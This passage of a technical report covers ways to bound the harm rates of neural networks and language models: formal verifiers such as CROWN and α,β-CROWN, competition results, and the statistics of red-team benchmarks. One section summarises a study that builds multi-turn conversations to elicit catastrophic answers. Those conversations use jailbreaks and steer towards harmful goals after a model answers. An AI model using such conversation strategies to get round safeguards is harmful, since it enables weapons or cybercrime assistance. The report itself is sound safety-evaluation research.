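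$$y \le \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j + b,$$

and swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the lower limit. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the evaluator applies it to both limits. If the last unit computes the harm score, its upper limit is $U$.

Take a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and the harm score

$$h(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

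Each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives $U = 2$. The true worst case is 1, because $h(x) = |x|$. The bound is loose because the calculation lets $x$ be $1$ in the first term and $-1$ in the second.

Splitting the box at 0 fixes this. On $[-1, 0]$ the first ReLU always returns 0 and the second returns at most 1, so the bound is 1. The other half gives the same bound. The worst case is therefore at most 1, and running the network on $x = 1$ confirms that it is exactly 1.

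The looseness compounds in deep networks because the calculation treats related numbers as independent at every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this on small digit classifiers when they replaced a tighter method with intervals at some inner layers. This raised the upper bounds by up to 4 in a four-layer network and by up to 750 in a six-layer one.

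### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

The tighter method was CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. It keeps track of how each unit depends on the original input. To do this it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input $t$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha\, t \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(t - l)$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. If $t$ can't change sign within the region, the ReLU is already a straight line there and needs no approximation.

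In the example, the upper lines are $\mathrm{relu}(x) \le (1+x)/2$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$. Their sum is 1 for every $x$, so CROWN gets the exact answer without splitting.

For a deeper network, CROWN starts at the harm score and works backwards. It writes the score as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, then replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. Substituting the linear layer below gives a weighted sum of the units one layer down, and CROWN repeats these steps until it reaches the input. This gives a bound $h(x) \le a \cdot x + c$, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. The limits $l$ and $u$ for each inner unit come from the same procedure, with that unit treated as the output.

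The choice of $\alpha$ affects how tight the bound is. Suppose the harm score is $1 - \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, which has a maximum of 1 on the same box. Both ReLUs now have negative weights, so the calculation uses their lower lines, $\alpha_1 x$ and $-\alpha_2 x$. The bound is $1 + |\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$. Equal slopes give the exact answer of 1, and slopes of 1 and 0 give 2. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts these slopes by gradient descent, in a version of the method known as α-CROWN. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search needn't find the best ones.

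### Dual bounds

Dual methods turn the search for the highest harm into a minimisation in which every candidate solution gives a valid upper bound. Stopping the optimiser early therefore still gives a valid bound, and running it longer only tightens the bound.

Suppose a region consists of the inputs in a box $B$ that also satisfy a condition $c(x) \ge 0$. For any multiplier $\beta \ge 0$,

$$\max_{x \in B,\; c(x) \ge 0} h(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in B}\,\{\,h(x) + \beta\, c(x)\,\}.$$

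Wherever the condition holds, the added term is zero or positive, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. The right-hand side is also easier to compute, because its maximum doesn't require the condition to hold.

For example, suppose the linear bound on harm is $1 - x$, the box is $[-1, 1]$ and the condition is $x \ge 0$. The resulting bound is 2 with $\beta = 0$, 1.5 with $\beta = 0.5$, and 1, the best possible, with $\beta = 1$. An evaluator who stopped at $\beta = 0.5$ would still have a valid bound.

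CROWN's slopes work in a similar way. Xu and colleagues point out that the slopes are equivalent to the dual variables of a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Given the same limits on the inner units, the best slopes reach the same bound as the linear programme. Xu and colleagues often got tighter bounds than this by adjusting the slopes to improve the inner limits too.

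### The full verifier

α,β-CROWN uses these slopes and multipliers to compute the bounds in the branch-and-bound loop described earlier, with regions of inputs as the groups. It first runs an attack to look for an input above the tolerable level of harm. It then closes every region, or branch, whose bound is no higher than that level and splits the others, and the $\beta$ multipliers handle the conditions that each split adds. If time runs out, the highest bound among the open branches is still a valid upper bound on the worst case, though it may be loose.

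Splitting on inputs, as in the example above, works well for networks with few inputs. A small colour image has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each would create $2^{3072}$ boxes. For image networks, verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead. One branch contains the inputs for which a chosen ReLU is on (its own input is zero or positive), and the other contains those for which it is off. The ReLU is exactly linear in each branch. If $k$ ReLUs can be either on or off in the region, there are at most $2^k$ combinations.

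A verifier is sound if its proofs and counterexamples are always genuine, and complete if it also gives a definite answer for every network in finite time. Intervals and CROWN are sound but incomplete, because the bound may stay above the tolerable level even when the true worst case is below it. Splitting can make them complete, but some combinations of "on" and "off" contradict each other, and Xu and colleagues found that bound propagation alone can't always detect that such a branch contains no inputs. Their verifier uses a linear programming solver to check, and was still about 30 times as fast as a basic version that used linear programmes for all its bounds.

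No known method for finding the exact maximum output of a ReLU network avoids exponential time in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems with no known fast general method. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. It then constructs a network whose output can reach a certain value only if such an assignment exists. A fast way to find the exact maximum of any ReLU network would therefore solve all such logic problems quickly.

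### What current verifiers can solve

The worst case is a poor guide to typical networks, so researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN came first. On the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

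| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
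| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Methods for verifying the ACAS Xu networks have become much faster. When researchers first verified them, single problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. The benchmarks also aren't random samples of real problems. For example, the designers of the CIFAR-100 set removed the cases that plain CROWN could prove.

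Memory also limits the size of the networks these methods can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They nearly halved peak memory on such a network by dividing the work between two graphics processors. But in their branch-and-bound runs with α-CROWN, the slopes took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights doesn't remove the main obstacle.

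Some accepted proofs may be wrong, because the correct answer to most problems is unknown and the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, ACT, claimed all 200 proofs on the vision-transformer benchmark, while the next best tool claimed 123. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples from that benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound tools. ACT also had ten results marked incorrect on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

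SobolBox, another entrant, searches for the highest and lowest outputs and accepts a property as proved if the range it finds contains no violation. It therefore treats the worst harm found as if it were an upper bound. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of 21 problems about generated images, the organisers marked two of its answers incorrect.

A smaller problem is that many verifiers analyze a network as if it used exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step, so an output very close to the limit can fall on the wrong side of it. An evaluator can leave a margin below the tolerable level or use a verifier that accounts for rounding. A longer-term goal of Ladner and colleagues is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

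### Attention layers and language models

Language models are harder to bound than image classifiers of the same size, partly because of attention. An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit a ReLU. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier.

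Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tighten the bounds by using the constraint that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, the ranges allow the first and second weights to both equal 0.5. But because the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3. The first token therefore always gets the most attention, by at least 0.2.

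Zhang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Using 60 sentences in which a name appears twice, they checked whether an attention head in the first layer would keep attending most to the same token under small changes to the input. For changes of up to 0.0005 in each number that represents the tokens, they certified this for all 60 sentences with one head but for only one sentence with another. Earlier research had assigned both heads the same role, based on their behavior on unaltered inputs.

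These results are much weaker than a bound on harmful text because they concern only where an attention head attends, and they hold only in tiny regions. By the paper's estimate, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so a region that small contains no other prompt.

The certificates for several layers also depend on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, and they found no counterexample in 450 attempts. But a sampled estimate of the error can be too low for the same reason as a sampled estimate of a Lipschitz constant. The paper also proves a limit on the error, but this limit is far looser. On a small four-layer test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven limit.

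Bounding a whole answer adds another difficulty, because one run of a language model gives scores only for the next token. A bound on the first run does not cover the very large number of possible continuations.

### Bounding the probability of a bad output

The same methods can bound the rate of harm instead of the worst case. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) bounds the probability that the output is unsafe when inputs follow a stated distribution. The algorithm divides the inputs into boxes and bounds the output on each. These bounds show that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and leave the rest undecided. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of unsafe output, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

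In the earlier example, $h(x) = |x|$. If $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, and a score above 0.7 counts as harmful, the true harm rate is 0.3. Suppose the range is cut into four equal boxes. The two in the middle never score above 0.5, so they are safe, and the harm rate is at most 0.5. Halving the two outer boxes at $\pm 0.75$ produces outermost pieces that are entirely harmful. Their total probability is 0.25, so the harm rate is at least 0.25. Halving the undecided pieces at $\pm 0.625$ shows that the parts nearer the centre are safe, which lowers the upper bound to 0.375. Further splits would bring the bounds closer together.

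The bounds hold with certainty for the stated distribution, whereas bounds from random testing hold only at a confidence level. Boetius and colleagues report solving a set of problems based on ACAS Xu in an average of 21 seconds each, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound method. The general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, which researchers believe is harder than finding one.

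This method requires a formula for the deployment distribution. Such a formula is plausible for a few aircraft sensors or a simple model of loan applicants, but nobody has one for what users will type into a chatbot. If the formula gives a harmful region too little probability, the computed harm rate will be wrong for the deployed system even though the computation is exact.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

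General-purpose verifiers do not use knowledge of what a network has learned to do. Researchers who know how the network works may be able to prove more with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small one-layer transformers to return the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

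With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are $64^4$, or about 17 million, inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each further position multiplies the number of runs by 64. A shorter proof uses the explanation that the model attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. It bounds how strongly attention favours larger numbers and how reliably the copying works, then combines the worst cases. Some proofs of this kind need a number of steps that grows with $64^3$, about 262,000, or more slowly.

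Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs and found that shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees. Proofs based on a more faithful explanation of the model gave better ones. The main obstacle to a short proof with a strong guarantee was what they call structureless errors, small irregularities in the weights that no explanation accounts for. A short proof has to assume that each irregularity causes the largest error it could and that these errors add up, though in the real model they mostly cancel.

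Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the approach in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Checking the proof was about three times as fast as testing every input, and the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

These proofs put an upper bound on the share of inputs that get wrong answers, which is a harm rate if a wrong answer counts as harm. A guarantee that 95% of inputs get correct answers does not bound the worst-case harm, because every remaining input could cause the maximum harm on the scale. Both studies also used networks far smaller than GPT-2 small, which is itself tiny by current standards.

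### Writing harm as a condition on the outputs

All these methods require a precise formula for harm and a precise region of inputs. For an image classifier, the usual condition is that no wrong class scores higher than the right one. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on electricity grids, the designers added layers that calculate how much the network's plan violates physical limits on voltage and power flow. The maximum of that output is a worst-case harm as this report uses the term. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 problems.

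For text, an evaluator could attach a judge to the language model in the same way and bound the judge's score. The judge would also have to be a network, and including its weights in the calculation makes the bound looser and the computation larger. The proof does not cover any kind of harm that the judge fails to detect.

The choice of region is just as important. In the competition's image benchmarks, a typical problem covers a small box around one image, such as all changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Proofs for a thousand test images give no bound for images outside their boxes, and covering every possible image of 3,072 numbers would take more than $10^{6000}$ such boxes. Some networks with few inputs are exceptions. One benchmark on control systems requires proofs over all permitted states, which have only two to six dimensions.

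A box around an image has a clear meaning because people see no difference when every pixel changes by 1/255. Text has no obvious equivalent. The safeNLP benchmark uses two sets of sentences, one of them medical questions. Its designers altered each sentence without changing its meaning, sometimes using a language model. A separate model converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gave every point in the box the same label.

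Of the 1,080 boxes, 662 contained a point with the wrong label. Such a point is a counterexample to the formula, but it may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A box may also leave out a paraphrase that the designers didn't think of. The proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the larger model that produced them. For the 418 boxes with a proof, an evaluator still has to argue separately that the sentences users will send fall inside the boxes.

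## Upper bounds from random testing

Random testing requires only samples from the deployment distribution and a judge for the outputs. The evaluator doesn't need a formula for the distribution and may be able to sample from it by, for example, replaying a random selection of real queries. The resulting bounds apply to the harm rate and hold at a given confidence level.

### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

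If the harm rate is $r$, then $n$ independent trials are all harmless with probability $(1-r)^n$. At a high $r$ that would take a lot of luck, so a clean result counts against high rates. The usual upper bound $U$ is the rate at which a clean result would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The bound is false only if the true rate is above $U$, in which case a clean run of that length had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

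*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to benchmarks for language models. AdvBench, for example, contains 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful output, the harm rate is at most 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. With 2,100 prompts and no harmful outputs, the upper bound falls to 0.14%, or one in 701.

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$, the bound is close to $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They advised using it for $n$ above 30. At $n = 30$ it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%.

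Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean trials needed to certify a given upper bound on the harm rate. At 95% confidence, a bound of 1% takes 299 clean trials, 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956. These numbers don't depend on how many prompts are possible, so 299 clean trials give the same bound whether users choose among a thousand prompts or $10^{250}$.

If $k$ of the trials produce harmful outputs, the evaluator looks for the rate at which $k$ or fewer would have had a probability of 5%:

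$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,U^j(1-U)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

This is the upper end of the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, and for $k = 0$ it is the formula above. One harmful output in 520 raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. Many papers report a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Nazeri and colleagues use this version, which gives an upper bound of 0.71% for no harmful outputs in 520. It helps to check which version each paper uses before comparing published bounds.

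### From a rate to harms per day

A harm rate of 0.57% sounds low. At a million queries a day, it amounts to about 5,700 harmful outputs a day.

That figure is a limit on the expected number, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions and decisions. A Bayesian forecast averages over all the rates that are still possible, weighted by a prior (a statement of how likely each rate seemed before the test). With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, 520 clean trials give an expected 1,900 harmful outputs a day. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when nothing is known, gives 960. The paper notes that such priors can give conflicting results, and it recommends building in what is already known about the system. An evaluator who has to show that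 harm stays under a limit should use 5,700. A company that used that figure to decide how many people to hire to handle complaints would probably hire too many.

### What random tests say about the maximum

When the judge returns a graded score, random tests also let the evaluator bound the probability of harm worse than any seen in testing. A single draw from the deployment distribution misses the most harmful 1% with probability 0.99, and 299 independent draws all miss it with probability $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. So after 299 draws, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the distribution is worse than the worst case seen. This holds for any harm function, smooth or not.

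This bound doesn't limit how much worse that 1% can be. If the worst of the 299 scored 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, the remaining 1% could all score 10. The average harm is then at most $0.99 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 10 = 3.07$, but the upper bound on the maximum is still 10. At a million queries a day, up to 10,000 outputs a day could be worse than anything the evaluator saw. More draws shrink the share to 0.1% after 2,995 and 0.01% after 29,956, but no finite number brings it to zero. Estimating the harm in that share requires an assumption about how scores are distributed above the highest one observed.

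### Prompts that come in families

Benchmark prompts are rarely independent. Benchmarks often consist of many variants of a limited number of templates, and a model that refuses one variant of a template will probably refuse the next. This makes a result with no failures more likely to occur by chance, so the bound for independent trials is too low.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

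$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts within a family. Dividing $n$ by it gives an effective sample size. Suppose 520 prompts form 26 families of 20, with $\rho = 0.1$. The design effect is 2.9, the effective sample size is 179, and a clean run gives a bound of about 1.7%.

Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model. In that model each family has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with mean $r$. With $f$ families and $c = 1/\rho - 1$, a clean run has probability

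$$\left[\,\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\left(1 - \frac{c\,r}{c+i}\right)\right]^{f}.$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives a bound of about 1.1% for the same example, nearly twice the 0.57% for independent prompts. If the verdicts within a family always agree ($\rho = 1$), the test is equivalent to only 26 independent trials, and the bound is 10.9%.

The evaluator can't estimate $\rho$ from the verdicts of a clean run, because they are all the same. The estimate has to come from graded scores or from a similar model that did produce some harmful outputs, and either source adds an assumption. Counting families instead of prompts avoids the need to estimate $\rho$ but makes the bound much less precise.

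### Counting the wrong thing

A bound also depends on what counts as one trial. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 (a report on the model's properties and test results). Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. If each prompt is one trial, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the four cases are counted in prompts while the judge scored 1,640 responses.

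Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response, which can't be calculated from the information in the card. If a prompt counted as flagged whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. According to the card, one of them disrupted the model in about half of the samples, so dividing 4 by 1,640 would understate the rate. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent would also make the estimate look more precise than it is.

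The reporting problem continued after Claude 2 became obsolete. Kaur reviewed nine developers' reports from 2023 to 2025 and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the reports described how strongly the trials depended on each other.

### Stopping and starting again

An evaluator can stop at any time during a run of tests with no failures, and the 95% upper bound is still valid. The bound is false only if the run stayed clean for so long that the chance of this was below 5%, and the reason for stopping doesn't change that chance. The blog Decision Science News simulated defects with true rates of 0.1% to 0.3%. When testing stopped halfway to the first defect, almost all the upper bounds were above the true rate.

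The bound is unreliable if the evaluator discards a run after the first harmful output and starts again. A system with a harm rate just above 1% has nearly a 5% chance of passing 299 trials cleanly. In ten attempts, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, and someone who sees only the clean run can't tell that others were discarded. The bound is also unreliable if the evaluator computes a new one after every trial and publishes the lowest.

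Patching the system between attempts doesn't remove the problem. If all ten versions have a harm rate just above 1%, the chance that at least one of them passes is still about 40%. The evaluator also can't count clean trials from before a patch toward the new version's total. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much less reliable the program becomes.

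One correction is to set the number of trials and the number of permitted failures in advance. Certifying that the rate of harmful outputs is below 1% takes 299 trials if no harmful outputs are allowed and 473 if one is. Another correction is to divide the 5% chance of a false certificate among the attempts, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 trials without a harmful output, and each later attempt needs about 69 more than the one before. The total chance of a false certificate stays below 5% however many attempts there are.

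### A judge that misses harms

So far the calculations count the outputs that the judge flags, which may be fewer than the harmful ones. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags an output that really is harmful. The rate of flagged outputs is at least $s$ times the harm rate, so

$$r \le \frac{\text{upper bound on the flagged rate}}{\text{lower bound on } s}.$$

False alarms raise the flagged rate and make the bound looser, but they can't make it false.

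Suppose the evaluator gives the judge 100 outputs known to be harmful and it flags 90. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but the exact lower bound is 82.4%, allowing a 2.5% chance of error. If the judge then flags none of 520 test outputs, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.71%, again allowing a 2.5% chance of error. Dividing 0.71% by 82.4% gives an upper bound of 0.86% on the rate of harmful outputs, at 95% confidence overall.

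The 100 examples have to resemble the harmful outputs this system would produce. The judge that looks for three chemical names could catch every example that uses them and miss every answer that describes the same substances in other words. For such answers $s$ is zero, so no number of trials gives a bound.

### When users differ from the test

The harm rate in a test applies to the test distribution, and users may send something else. Write $T(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ in the test and $D(x)$ for its probability in deployment, and suppose that $D(x)$ is never more than $w$ times $T(x)$. Then

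$$\sum_x D(x)\,p(x) \;\le\; w \sum_x T(x)\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability. In words, the harm rate in deployment is at most $w$ times the harm rate in the test. The smallest possible $w$ is the largest density ratio between the two distributions. A clean run of 520 gives 5.7% in deployment if $w = 10$, and nothing useful once $w$ reaches 174. The factor can't be improved without more information, because all the harm might lie exactly where the ratio is largest.

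If the ratio has no upper limit, the test gives no useful upper bound on harm. Kaur describes the extreme case, in which the model is harmful only on inputs that the test almost never draws and users almost always send. The test then finds no harm, even though nearly every use is harmful.

Evaluators can sometimes account separately for the queries their test left out. If 3% of deployment queries are in languages that the test never included, and no other query is more than twice as common in deployment as in the test, the harm rate is at most $2 \times 0.57\% + 3\%$, or about 4.1%. This bound is pessimistic but safe because it counts every query in those languages as harmful.

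The factor $w$ is a maximum over all inputs, so an estimate from two samples of prompts can be too low, as with a Lipschitz constant. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of 400 prompts, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average textual similarity of about 0.18 to each other and about 0.06 to the real queries. The benchmarks clearly don't represent ordinary use, although a similarity score can't be converted into $w$. They may be much closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

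A mismatch between the benchmark and real queries can also lower the bound. If only 1% of real queries resemble the benchmark and the rest are certain to be harmless, the bound falls from 0.57% to 0.0057%, or 57 harmful outputs per million queries. The evaluator needs other evidence that the remaining 99% are harmless, because the benchmark doesn't test them.

### When a clean benchmark is informative

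A clean run always gives some upper bound, but it may not tell the evaluator much about the question they care about. Kaur puts the question as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the model has an unacceptable harm rate $r$, or it has half that rate, which would be acceptable. A clean run of $n$ trials multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-r}{1-r/2}\right)^n.$$

For 520 trials and $r = 1\%$, the odds fall by a factor of about 14. For $r = 0.1\%$, they fall by a factor of 1.3, because a model with the unacceptable rate would probably have passed too. Here $r$ is the rate the evaluator wants to rule out, not a measured rate, and it is very low for the most serious harms.

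| | $r = 1\%$ | $r = 0.1\%$ | $r = 0.01\%$ | $r = 0.001\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model with rate $r$ passes 520 trials | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Chance that it passes 2,100 trials | 0.0% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| Clean trials needed to halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Clean trials needed to cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

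How far the odds should fall depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay needs the hundredfold reduction. Kaur assumes that a benchmark can feasibly contain at most 100,000 trials. At that size, a clean result can't halve the odds if the rate to be ruled out is below about 0.0014%. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The argument assumes that trials are roughly independent, but it also covers attackers who adapt to the model's answers, provided the evaluator counts a whole campaign of attacks as one trial.

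Kaur also argues that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, this is so when $r$ is above about 0.13%, and even a single failure counts in the model's favour when $r$ is above about 0.27%. A model with a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, so one failure favours the lower rate, and zero failures favour it more.

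Kaur then checked eight well-known test suites. At $r = 1\%$, seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. At 0.1%, none is large enough. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench would detect the difference only 22.6% of the time. On the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, this rises to 59.3%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

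Size is the only property of each suite that affects these figures. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite and treated the prompts as independent, so the audit doesn't rank the suites by quality. Allowing for families of prompts would make every suite look weaker. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

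### Certifying conversations

Random testing doesn't require a fixed list of prompts. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used it in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* to bound the probability that a whole conversation leads to a catastrophic answer. They started with 68 harmful goals, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but less harmful questions, such as questions about Alfred Nobel for a goal about explosives.

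A random procedure then combines these questions into conversations. One version picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, a text meant to get round the model's safeguards. Two others move between questions with similar meanings, and one of these two versions has to finish close to the harmful goal. The fourth moves towards the goal after the model answers and away from it after a refusal. For each goal and version, Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. Each conversation counts as one trial, so the questions inside it needn't be independent.

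The headline result is a lower bound on risk. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with random questions and jailbreaks, the median interval ran from 72% to 94%, and the paper highlights the lower end as a certified risk of over 70%. This shows that the model was unsafe in such conversations. A claim of safety depends on the upper end, which 50 conversations can't make very low. Even with no catastrophic answers, the interval reaches 7.1%, which was the median result for Amazon's Nova Premier on cybercrime with the same procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 had a median upper end of 10.6% for chemical and biological weapons with all four versions, which corresponds to one catastrophic answer in 50.

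Every interval also has its own chance of error. With 68 goals, four versions and six models, there are 1,632 intervals, and up to about 80 could be expected to miss the true value. The intervals don't allow for mistakes by GPT-4o, and they apply only to conversations that this procedure generates. That space of conversations is vast, as Wang and colleagues say, but real attackers write their own questions, and nobody knows the density ratio between their conversations and the generated ones.

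### The older argument from software reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same limit decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

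Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing alone would take to demonstrate a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure probability, so a convincing test would take even longer.

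They also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. One program was projected to reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

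Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing is enough. Language models are closer to this case than flight software is, since a developer can run many copies at once. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about three clean trials for every expected use in a period to show that the system will produce fewer than one harmful output, on average, in that period. At a million queries a day, that is three million trials to cover one day, which a large company could run, and over a billion to cover a year. False alarms from the judge then become an obstacle, because if it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, people have to check 300 of them in the three million trials and over 100,000 in the billion.

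Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian calculation to examine whether other evidence could make up for missing tests. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for $t$ hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another $t$ hours. An even chance of running another $10^9$ hours therefore requires $10^9$ hours of testing without failure. With less testing, most of the confidence has to come from prior beliefs. For example, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but is willing to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone could justify beliefs that strong. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems, all of which met their targets. If each project had the same unknown chance of success, the chance that the next system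 meets its target is only $11/12$. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence improves the result, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

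## Estimating harms too rare to appear in tests

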